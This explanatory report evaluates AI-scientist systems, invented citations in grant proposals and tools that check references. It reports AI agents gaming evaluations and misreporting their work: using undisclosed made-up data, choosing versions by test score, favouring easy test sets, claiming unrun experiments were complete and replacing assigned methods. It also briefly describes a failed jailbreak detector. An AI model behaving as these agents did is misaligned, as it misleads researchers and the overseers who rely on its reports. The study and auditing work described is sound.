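An AI scientist system that chooses a poor idea can still do useful work, because a sound study will show that the idea is poor. A faulty study can make the same idea look good, and other scientists may then build on it. Since 2025, several groups have let AI systems run whole studies and checked the results. Most of the papers and reports contained errors, but only some of those errors would have misled researchers on the next project.

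### What Kosmos gets right and wrong

Kosmos, Edison Scientific's system for data analysis, starts from a dataset and a broad question and works for up to 12 hours. In each round it runs up to ten analyses and literature searches, adds the results to a shared record and uses it to plan the next round. It then writes three or four reports that cite a source for every statement.

Its builders describe their own accuracy test in *Kosmos*. They took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Scientists then checked each statement with their own analysis or in the literature, without seeing the evidence that Kosmos had cited. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the rate depended on the type:

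| Basis of the statement | Share accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

(The builders give only the percentages, and these are the only counts that fit them.)

Interpretations did worst, and they matter most for choosing what to do next. A correct analysis shows that something happened in one dataset, but a scientist planning an experiment also needs an idea of why it happened.

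In one run, Kosmos investigated why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. Its analysis showed that the raw materials for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had fallen while finished nucleotides had risen. Its literature search showed that cells can save energy by recycling nucleotides. From these findings, Kosmos proposed that cooling switches on recycling. A human team had already reached that conclusion from the same data but had not yet published it. But Kosmos also concluded that the brains were not making more nucleotides from scratch. The data couldn't establish this because they recorded amounts at one moment, not rates of production. A lab that trusted this interpretation might skip an experiment it needed.

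Suppose a project needs one statement of each type to be true. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is

$$0.855 \times 0.821 \times 0.579 \approx 41\%$$

Errors in analysis and interpretation probably aren't independent, since a wrong analysis tends to produce a wrong interpretation, but the chance that both are correct can't exceed 57.9%. That figure is based on only 19 interpretations, so the true rate could be from about 36% to 77%.

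Kosmos also produced results that its users valued. Its builders highlight seven discoveries, three of which match findings that human teams had already made but Kosmos hadn't read. In the mouse study, its estimates for the 15 substances that changed most were almost identical to the human team's. Research groups working with the builders estimated that a full run equaled 6.14 months of their own work. The builders estimated 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. Neither estimate subtracts the time a scientist would need to find the wrong statements, which make up a fifth of the total.

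In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) ran an independent test of claims that Kosmos had drawn from three public datasets on radiation. They measured how often randomly chosen genes from the same data did at least as well as the genes Kosmos had named.

| Kosmos's claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly cells react to radiation through p53, a protective protein | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
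| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns down one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns up another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
| Twelve genes predict whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613 (0.5 is chance) | 1.7% |

Nusrat and Nusrat conclude that the CDO1 claim is well supported and the p53 claim is false. The OGT claim also failed. They call the 12-gene claim uncertain because 37% of random gene sets had at least as large an effect on the estimated risk.

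Both clear verdicts seem slightly too confident. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match or a perfect reversal would occur by chance 8% of the time (2 in 24). The data could hardly have settled the p53 claim either way, and Kosmos's mistake was to present it as a discovery. In a set of 20,000 genes, about 78 would correlate as strongly as CDO1 by chance, so if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching all the genes, it was bound to find one that stood out. Nusrat and Nusrat checked the CDO1 claim on the data it came from, so it still needs a test on new cell lines.

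One clear success in four claims is compatible with the other test's 79.4%, although it looks much worse. The four claims were headline hypotheses, which are closer to interpretations than to single results, and a system that gets 57.9% of such claims right would get at most one of four right about a fifth of the time. The p53 claim would have been the most likely to mislead a lab, because it sounds like textbook biology. The lab could have irradiated dozens of cell lines before finding that there was no pattern.

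### Faults that readers can't see

An outsider could check the p53 claim because the data behind it were public. Luo and colleagues looked instead for faults that do not show in the finished paper. They tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, on a puzzle they had invented so that no model could know it from training. Each system had to write a program that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of colored shapes.

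The researchers looked for four faults and found two of them: choosing easy test data, and running many versions but reporting the one with the best test score. They found no training on the test data and no sign that the systems reported only flattering measures. They did find a fifth fault, which they hadn't been looking for.

To detect whether The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory trained on test data, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set. A program that had learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in three of 20 runs. In those runs and two others, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and the papers it wrote didn't always mention this. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

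For the last fault, the researchers gave each system five versions of a study, ranked by how well they had done before the final test. They then swapped the test scores so that the weakest version had the best score. The AI Scientist never chose the weakest version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Like the one zebrafish setting that seemed to work, a version chosen this way may have scored well by luck.

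The AI Scientist also favored easy test sets when it had access to the best earlier scores. It took 47.1% of its test sets from the easiest of five difficulty levels with those scores, and 18.0% without them. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four test sets on the list, regardless of which ones they were.

These faults could easily mislead the next project. A team that adopted a method because of its 100% score would spend weeks failing to reproduce that score, and the paper might give no clue why.

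Luo and colleagues also measured how much seeing the logs and code helps a reviewer detect faults. Their reviewer, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. With the paper alone, it was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, catching 78.3% of the faulty projects but also flagging 30.0% of the sound ones. If one project in ten were faulty, only about 22% of its flags would be correct. The researchers had to plant some of the faults by hand and didn't test human reviewers. Even so, asking for the logs and code seems worthwhile, since the paper alone barely helped the reviewer find faults.

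### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Both of those systems date from 2025. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger trial of newer agents. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents then wrote a paper on each proposal. They had the original code and data and no time limit.

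None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity test. In 90 papers, the text didn't match the code. In 85, some numbers contradicted the agent's records, and 68 reported work the agent hadn't done. But only two papers presented numbers typed into the code as if the agent had computed them.

*Beyond fabrication* used the files from this trial to find out where the bad numbers came from. The researchers examined 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and set aside 45 that weren't results. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. The other 53 were unsupported, of which 47 were real values from the wrong source and six had no source in the files. After a correction for how the researchers chose the sample, real values made up 81% of the unsupported numbers.

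One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the score of the older method the new one was supposed to improve on. Another gave a standard deviation as an average error. A third reported that its method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only matching figure in the files was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds.

Such errors differ greatly in how much harm they would do. Some papers reported ten repetitions when the agent had run nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320. Another team could build on those papers without much trouble. The false fidelity score could lead a team to adopt a method that has no advantage. One paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied, so any result attributed to that term would have no basis.

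The count of 114 therefore overestimates how many papers would mislead a reader about what to do next. The judge found misleading comparisons or conclusions in 21 papers (16%), which is a better guide, though misreported numbers outside that category can also do harm. None of the 21 papers came from the three agents with the best integrity scores.

The finding that no paper met every condition is also less serious than it sounds, because a paper counted as incomplete if it lacked any required file, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Required files or records were missing or inadequate for 128 papers. More seriously, 83 papers missed scientific targets the scientists had set.

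### Giving up too early

An agent can also misdirect research by reporting that a good idea doesn't work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with the teams behind two AI papers that nobody outside those teams had seen. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research question from each paper, about six days and $3,000 worth of model use. The paper teams graded the results like conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

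The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after the first failures. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no internal signal would, which Viet Nguyen, who graded the agent's paper, called "a huge leap".

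A scientist who believed that conclusion might abandon a productive line of research, which is the opposite of pursuing a phantom program. The error would be hard to notice, as it is when a novelty check wrongly rejects a new idea.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. A complete and honest record would not have fixed these papers. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents had withdrawn their more exciting initial claims when the evidence went the other way.

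Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and that they themselves had answered the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Lee and colleagues found similar habits in the records of 64 runs from their larger trial. In 34 of those runs, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 58, it accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for instance, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then checked its work against that same schedule and reported that all 41 runs were complete.

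Lossfunk, an independent AI lab, ran into several of these problems in 2025 with a system it built from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. The system tried to turn four ideas into papers, and three of the attempts failed. When one experiment kept running out of time, the agents replaced the planning method they were supposed to test with a much simpler one. They also declared success after getting an error of exactly zero, which showed that something was broken. The lab published an account of these failures, but a less careful user could have published the results as real findings.

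The fourth idea was a way to detect prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The method looks for inconsistent answers, and it didn't work. This time the agents investigated why and found that a well-trained chatbot refuses in nearly the same words every time, which the method counts as a sign that the prompt was harmless. This negative result is useful because it gives other researchers an explanation to test.

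Agents4Science, an October 2025 conference that required an AI system as the main author, accepted the paper as a borderline case. The conference used both human and AI reviewers and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper also passed a code check, which is more than most conferences require. Acceptance alone would be weak evidence of quality. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that are accepted.

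### Whether newer models do better

Stronger models weren't clearly better at rejecting planted documents, but the results of Lee and colleagues show much clearer progress in reporting their own work accurately:

| Agent | Papers that passed every integrity criterion, of 15 | Integrity criteria passed | Scientists' criteria passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
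| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% |

OpenAI's newer agent produced almost twice as many passing papers as its older one, and Anthropic's count rose from zero with Claude Opus 5 to four with Opus 5.5. Six agents had no passing papers, even when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria instead of all of them, so the strictness of the original rule doesn't explain those results.

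Strictness does matter at the top of the table. The judge applied about 18 integrity criteria to each paper. If an agent passes each with a probability of 97.8%, independently of the others, the chance of a clean paper is

$$0.978^{18} \approx 67\%$$

So even an agent that rarely makes such errors would make at least one in about a third of its papers, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's actual rate.

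GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers and may have favored its own. *Beyond fabrication* tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of them. Claude passed 12 on integrity, whereas GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30, so the total of 114 failures depends partly on the judge. But Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents the cleanest by a wide margin, so favoritism probably doesn't explain their lead.

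The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) measured progress in simulated worlds whose laws it already knew. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a simple AI scientist that explores five of these worlds. Each has about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, so Albert has to experiment and can't rely on textbook knowledge from its model's training. Scores rose considerably over six months of model releases. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash had found every relationship in a world built around cause and effect. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three of the five laws.

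These are the best of three attempts in each world, so an ordinary run would do worse. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), a longer account of the same test, also acknowledges that the score ignores false laws. A system that finds three real laws and invents two gets the same score as one that finds three and invents none. A scientist who picked one of the first system's five laws at random to build on would have a 40% chance of picking an invented one. The number of false laws would be more useful than the score for predicting phantom research programs, and ARIA wants to penalize false laws in future versions of the benchmark.

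### Tests in real laboratories

Edison Scientific ran the accuracy test of its Kosmos system, Lossfunk judged its own system, and ARIA designed both Albert and its worlds. Outsiders ran the other trials. Builders choose which reports to test and which discoveries to highlight, so their results are a weaker guide to what a typical user would get. Their figures aren't necessarily biased, though, and Lossfunk was very open about its failures.

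Nearly all of these trials also took place entirely on computers. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that software can test a proposed mathematical solution almost for free, whereas a biological experiment is slow, costly and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but Zitnik describes the full loop, in which a system proposes an idea, receives the experimental result and revises the idea, as "still often anecdotal". Readers also can't tell from the confirmed findings how many others failed, unless the builders publish those too.

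ARIA is funding 12 projects that could provide better evidence. Its *AI in Science* says ARIA received 245 applications and doubled the budget to £6 million. The projects include a search for Alzheimer's treatments, the design of cancer vaccines and research on how batteries age. Edison Scientific and University College London have a project on why a part of the cell that breaks down waste fails with age.

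*AI Scientist*, ARIA's call for proposals, offered each team up to £500,000 and nine months to work on two problems, one that the team expects its system to solve and a harder one. It asked teams to start by January 2026, so those that kept to the schedule should have finished this autumn. The harder problems will probably be more informative, because ARIA wants to know whether the systems can recover when an experiment fails.

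## What happens when invented evidence enters grant proposals and research agendas

Funders commit most research money on the strength of a written proposal, before anyone has run an experiment. A false premise can therefore do more harm in a proposal than in a finished paper. If a published article cites a paper that doesn't exist, its authors have usually done their study anyway, and readers can find the fake and complain. A proposal with the same fake can commit a lab to years of work, and hardly anyone outside the funder will ever read it. Unfunded proposals generally stay on researchers' computers or in university archives, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*. The people who catch invented references in journals can't check these proposals, so that job falls to a few reviewers, who often have many others to read.

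Several things limit the damage. Most applications fail, and a failed one wastes only the time spent writing and reading it. Reviewers often know the field well and may notice the invented evidence. A scientist who wins a grant may discover the mistake in the first week, when looking for the cited paper's protocol, although the lab may already have hired somebody to do the work.

### More applications, less time for each

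The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports figures from 12 funders the institute works with. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. If both figures cover the same programs, applications grew by about a third in 2025 ($1.57 / 1.17 \approx 1.34$). Growth since 2022 ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

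Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, think AI is responsible for a significant part of this. But they wrote in *Nature* that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link, as Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports. There are other plausible causes, such as falling success rates. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder, applications rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. That leaves about 28% as many grants per application as before ($0.5 / 1.8$). Scientists whose chances have fallen that far have good reason to apply more often, even without AI.

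The applications also look better. Only 5% fell below the funders' quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Some of that improvement may predate chatbots, and it could reflect better science or just better writing. Rees and Wilsdon fear that reviewers facing many good applications will have to choose almost arbitrarily.

If a funder awards a fixed number of grants, more applications will lead it to fund more phantom research programs only if false premises become more common or reviewers miss more of them. Suppose it awards 100 grants a year, and 1% of applications rest on a false premise that reviewers can't see. It will fund about one such project whether it receives 500 applications or 785. But reviewers could easily miss more false premises as applications increase, because 57% more applications in the same number of hours leaves 36% less time for each.

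False premises could become more common too. Rees said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that with AI agents "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero". Writing a proposal by hand takes weeks, and applicants spend some of that time reading, which gives them a fair chance of discovering that a paper behind their idea doesn't exist. They lose that chance if an agent does the reading and writing in an afternoon.

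### The nearest thing to an audit

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the references in grant applications, apart from Greenberg's look at how funded proposals cited a single claim. The closest recent study, *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), estimated how much of each application's abstract a language model had written, but didn't check references. It used confidential applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) from two large US universities, including unsuccessful ones. The estimates came from comparing each abstract's vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and of those 2021 abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5.

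When the same investigator used more AI, the proposal was more similar to work the agency had funded the year before. At NIH, going from low to high AI use was associated with an increase of about four percentage points in the chance of funding, while at NSF there was no clear link. The comparison can't show that AI caused the success, since scientists may use it more on proposals they have also worked harder on. The final version, in *PNAS*, covers 5,700 applications and 131,000 awards, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

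This could make phantom research either easier or harder to catch. Reviewers know recently funded topics well, so they may be more likely to notice when they haven't heard of a supposed result on one of them. But they may also be less suspicious of it. An invented result that fits what researchers in the field already expect gives a reviewer little reason to look it up, and language models are good at producing what people expect.

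### What NIH prohibits

In July 2025, NIH, the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would reject applications if AI had "substantially developed" all or any section of them, because it expects applicants to propose their own ideas (NIH, 2025). It also limited each principal investigator to six applications a year, except for training grants and conferences. Some investigators had used AI tools to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

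NIH also warned that using AI may lead to fabricated citations. If it detects AI after making an award, it can refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the US Public Health Service, which includes NIH. Meanwhile, NIH can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or end the grant.

The limit of six should stop the most extreme cases, but NIH expects it to affect relatively few people, and one application is enough to start a phantom program. The ban's weakness is that it concerns who developed the application, not whether its premise is true. The postdoc in the zebrafish example got her idea from a chatbot. If she had then written every word of the proposal herself, software that detects AI-generated text would have found nothing, even though the 2023 paper does not exist. Under the same ban, a careful applicant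 who let AI draft a section and then checked every source could lose the grant.

In May 2026, NIH and ORI staff published a reminder about these rules. NIH again told applicants to check their references and said that presenting non-existent ones as real "could constitute data fabrication". It also repeated that reviewers may not use generative AI for their critiques. A reviewer who doubts a reference can still search for it, but can't give the proposal to an AI agent to check the whole reference list.

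### When an invented reference is misconduct

Under the rules ORI enforces, a finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice and evidence that the researcher more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The rules cover proposing research as well as reporting it, so an application can contain misconduct even if nobody funds it.

Imagine that three applicants give reviewers the same false premise by citing the same invented reference. Alice knowingly leaves the fake reference in. Ben is reckless, because he knows that his chatbot makes up references but doesn't care enough to check. Carla searches for the title, finds one of the entries that Google Scholar now has for non-existent papers, and believes it. She has probably made an honest error, which isn't misconduct.

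Ben's case is the hardest to prove. In ORI's *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), recklessness means "indifference to a known risk", and the institution must show that Ben himself knew of the risk, not just that he should have been more careful. Resnik and Hosseini would call anyone who doesn't check a chatbot's references reckless. That may be too hasty, because a scientist whose assistant searches the web could sincerely believe that it cites only papers it has found.

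Before 2024 the rules didn't define recklessness, and at least one decision came closer to imposing a general duty to check. HCCA, an association for compliance staff, reported that the judge in the 2018 Kreipke case found that including data and images without validating them was a failure of "proper care or caution" and showed indifference to the risk that they were false.

An even bigger obstacle is that a reference may not count as data. According to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*, ORI's separate August 2026 guidance on generative AI draws much the same line as Resnik and Hosseini, so an invented citation may not count as fabrication unless it serves as data. The August guidance is more cautious than the May reminder.

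An invented reference in a grant proposal probably isn't misconduct, even if it is the one that justifies a three-year project, though invented pilot results clearly would be. NIH can still punish the applicant under its AI policy, since a funder doesn't need a misconduct finding to enforce its rules.

Misconduct is also hard to prove. ORI wants institutions to look beyond AI detectors, whose output alone isn't enough to establish it. The best evidence of what an applicant knew might be their conversation with the chatbot, but Ankura notes that such records may be spread across personal devices, browser sessions and temporary chat histories. Applicants who disclose their use of AI may find it easier to defend themselves, though they can still be found to have committed misconduct.

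Some academics think people already overreact to invented references. Jim Miller, a professor quoted in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), compares listing one to driving 3 mph over the limit. That comparison seems about right for a background reference nobody needed, but it is too lenient for a reference that won somebody a grant.

### Who checks the references

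The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has a more specific rule than NIH. Its *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026) allows applicants to use generative AI to follow new research and collect references, but requires them to check by hand that the references are real and accurate. They must also declare and label what the AI produced, and may not submit an application that AI generated directly. Australia's two main research councils also allow AI assistance and hold applicants responsible for accuracy, according to the Australian Academy of Science.

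The Chinese rule is better aimed at phantom research because it lets applicants use AI but requires its output to be checked. However, it leaves that checking to the applicants. NSFC also tells universities to verify that their scientists' applications are truthful, but doesn't say how to check the references. It is much stricter about applicants' own publications, requiring them to upload the full text of each representative paper on their CV. Applicants can't upload a paper that doesn't exist, so also requiring the two or three papers that a project depends on would guard against invented ones with little extra work.

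NSFC does punish false applications. In its second misconduct bulletin of 2026, it announced 31 decisions, several for applications that were plagiarized, ghostwritten or based on false claims about the applicant's earlier work. In one case, it revoked a 2025 grant, recovered the money and barred the scientist from applying for three years. NSFC mentioned no invented references in any of the 31 decisions. Such references may be rare in Chinese applications, or NSFC may not look for them, or it may consider them too minor for a public reprimand.

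No funder appears to have announced that it checks references automatically. In the zebrafish example, the funder's software confirmed that the cited works existed, which is more than any real funder is known to do. NIH says it uses the latest technology to detect AI-generated text, and NSFC warns applicants about text that resembles other applications, but neither method tests whether a source is real. Universities' own checks may also miss invented sources. The Technical University of Denmark lets its scientists screen proposals with the plagiarism checker iThenticate, but warns in *Attention points and tools to check research grant applications* that the software will probably not flag false links. Some publishers already screen references when they receive a manuscript.

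Funders are more interested in using AI to judge proposals. RoRI's *AI in Funding* describes UKRI projects to test AI for rejecting weak applications early, reviewing proposals, and summarizing other reviews. Such systems could help catch invented evidence if somebody designs them to do so. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in six proposals to a UK research council and tested how well language models detected them. Models that reviewed one section at a time did best. The flaws concerned funding, timeline, competency, alignment, clarity and impact, so the test can't show whether the models would have detected a missing source.

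Rees and Wilsdon would prefer funders to give less weight to the proposal and more to the applicant's record, with AI checking that the two are consistent. That should make it harder for someone with no relevant experience to win money with a fluent application. It would do little about an honest expert with a good record who believed a chatbot, and the zebrafish lab would probably have done well under such a system.

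### When a government sets the agenda

A research agenda can do more damage than a single proposal, because many labs write proposals to fit it. In May 2025, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" commission, chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of why so many American children have chronic diseases. The commission blamed diet, chemicals, inactivity, stress and too much medication. It also recommended new research, including studies of the long-term effects of medicines commonly prescribed to children.

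A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the more than 500 cited sources did not exist. The assessment listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as the first author of a paper on adolescents' mental health that she had not written. Other nonexistent papers were about the overuse of asthma drugs in children and the advertising of psychiatric drugs. NOTUS also found real papers that the assessment had misdescribed. The assessment cited one review to support a claim about psychotherapy, but the review had compared only drugs and placebos.

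The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and said that they did not "negate the substance of the report". The government then published a corrected version. It didn't say whether anyone had used AI, but *The Washington Post* found that some of the web addresses contained markers that OpenAI's software is known to leave.

Leavitt's defense could be correct. Other evidence shows that doctors do sometimes overprescribe, and long-term studies of children's medicines would be useful even if all seven papers had been left out. In that case, the argument for the recommended research did not depend on any of the seven, and the research is not phantom. But replacing the references cannot establish this. If a writer makes a claim first and looks for a source when challenged, the new source shows only that some support can be found, and the writer has no reason to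 look for papers that point the other way. For anyone planning research, the misdescribed review is the more serious error, because a search for its title would not expose it.

South Africa's government, by contrast, withdrew its draft national policy on AI when it turned out to cite works that don't exist. In both countries, outsiders could find the errors because the documents were public, but ordinary grant proposals aren't open to people outside the funder in this way.

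### What an audit of proposals would need to measure

An audit would need full applications, including unsuccessful ones, and some from before 2023 to show how often applicants made citation errors without chatbots. Qian and colleagues have shown that universities will share confidential applications with researchers. UKRI is also making data from up to 2,000 proposals available for research on AI in peer review, though it isn't clear whether the data include reference lists.

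Two thousand proposals would be too few to learn much about invented references that projects depend on. If proposals contain invented references about as often as published papers do, between 7 (at Topaz's rate of 1 in 277 for early 2026) and 32 (at the 1.6% in *Nature*'s sample) would have at least one. If an invented reference were the reason for the project in only one in 100 of those proposals, the audit would most likely find no such case.

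Misdescribed sources would be much easier to study. Auditors could pick the three most important citations in each of 500 proposals and have specialists read all 1,500 papers. At the 7.2% rate that Todd and colleagues found in ecology, about 108 of the papers would not support the claims they were cited for. The specialists shouldn't know which proposals won funding or used AI, and two of them should separately judge whether the project would still make sense without each source.

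The auditors would also need the reviewers' comments, to see how often anybody noticed, and the later history of the funded projects. The money lost is roughly

$$W = G \times s \times B \times f$$

where $G$ is the number of grants, $s$ the share that depend on a false premise, $B$ the average budget and $f$ the fraction spent before somebody finds out. For 1,000 grants of \$500,000 each, with half the money gone before anyone notices, a share of 0.2% would waste \$500,000, the price of one grant. A share of 2% would waste \$5 million. Nobody has measured $s$ or $f$, for proposals written with AI or without it.

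## Which checks on sources and evidence work

Checking that a paper exists couldn't catch the miscited bone-cell study or the spoiled tadpole experiment in the zebrafish example. Errors like these require harder checks, which researchers have tested less. Software is now good at deciding whether a paper exists and whether a given passage supports a claim, but there is much less evidence that it can find the right passage or judge the data behind it.

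### Taking references only from retrieved papers

The surest way to keep invented references out of a paper is to stop the model from writing them from memory. OpenScholar searches a store of open-access papers before it answers and cites the passages it finds. ScientistOne, Google's system for running whole studies, extends the idea to everything in a paper. To give every claim a recorded source, as the Chain-of-Evidence rule of Meng and colleagues requires, the system works in six steps:

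1. Starting from two to four papers, it follows citations through the Semantic Scholar database and collects 2,000 to 5,000 candidates.
2. A model picks about 500 relevant ones, and other agents read up to 100 of those in full and take notes.
3. Several agents write programs in parallel to solve the research problem. Separate software scores each version, and the system logs the results.
4. Before writing the paper, the system drafts a plain account in which every factual claim carries a tag. The tag points to a line in the log, for example, or to an entry in the reference list.
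5. Ordinary software confirms that each tagged item exists and that the main score matches the log. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and the system rewrites or drops whatever fails. It repeats this step until the account stops improving.
6. The system writes the paper from the account, and a verifier compares every claim with its source again, because rewording can change what a claim means.

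Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers to test the result. Five systems, all using the same language model, had each written three papers on each of five computing problems, such as spreading work evenly across processors.

| System | Invented references | Scores confirmed by running the code again | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
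| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |

ScientistOne and The AI Scientist both take their references from a database, and neither invented any. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory, and DeepScientist invented 21% of its references. The clean reference lists therefore seem to come from retrieval, which is much simpler to build than the whole chain. AutoResearchClaw's three failures were one entry repeated in three papers. The entry came from a hand-compiled list and gave a real paper an informal title.

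The columns also show that a system's result on one check is a poor guide to its result on another. DeepScientist had the most invented references, but its scores were the most reliable among the four rivals.

Meng and colleagues built both the winning system and the audit, and they had to modify the rival systems to run on these problems. They acknowledge that this unfairly lowered The AI Scientist's score for matching methods to code. People confirmed the invented references and failed scores that the audit flagged, but nobody estimated how many errors it missed. The reference counts are probably the most trustworthy result, because checking whether a title exists is fairly easy.

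The one ScientistOne paper that didn't match its code described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a simple routing program that used no language model. In Google's public summary, Meng and Pfister give the same phrase as an example of what the rival systems did. A reader who relied on the summary would blame the wrong system, and checking that the sources exist would not reveal the mistake.

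### Checking a list that already exists

ScientistOne is still an experimental prototype, so most scientists need a way to check references that they or a chatbot have already written. Sakai and colleagues designed HalluCiteChecker to do this in seconds on an ordinary laptop, without an internet connection or generative AI. It accepts a reference if the reference's title is at least 90% similar, letter by letter, to a title in its databases.

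That allows about six changes in a 60-character title. The tool would therefore accept a title with typing errors, but also one in which "mice" had become "rats". It checks only titles, so it would also miss invented authors listed with a real title. Its standard databases mainly cover computer science, mathematics and physics, so a biologist would have to add others or see many real papers flagged. Still, the tool works offline, which could be useful in grant review. NIH reviewers are not allowed to give a proposal to an AI agent, but they could probably run a tool that sends nothing over the internet and contains no generative model.

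Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, compared checkers on a common set of 2,526 references. Of these, 1,036 were sound and the rest had one of 14 kinds of error, from an identifier that leads nowhere to a realistic paper that nobody wrote. The results below are from the largest part of the set:

| Checker | Bad references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the identifier only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
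| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without search | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without search | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without search | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to five lookups | 99.0% | 43.1% |
| A rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Letting a model look things up made it wrongly flag many more real papers. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing, although every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues ran the two Claude tests about four months apart, so changes to the model may explain part of the difference. In the last row, fixed rules decide the easy cases and the model handles only the rest, which seems to be a better way to divide the work.

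That last result is probably too good to expect elsewhere. Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based program alongside the test, and they treat its score as an upper bound. Nearly all the sound references were machine-learning papers from 2021 to 2023, which databases cover well. Most models also too often flagged papers published after their training ended, and a scientist planning a new project will cite many of those.

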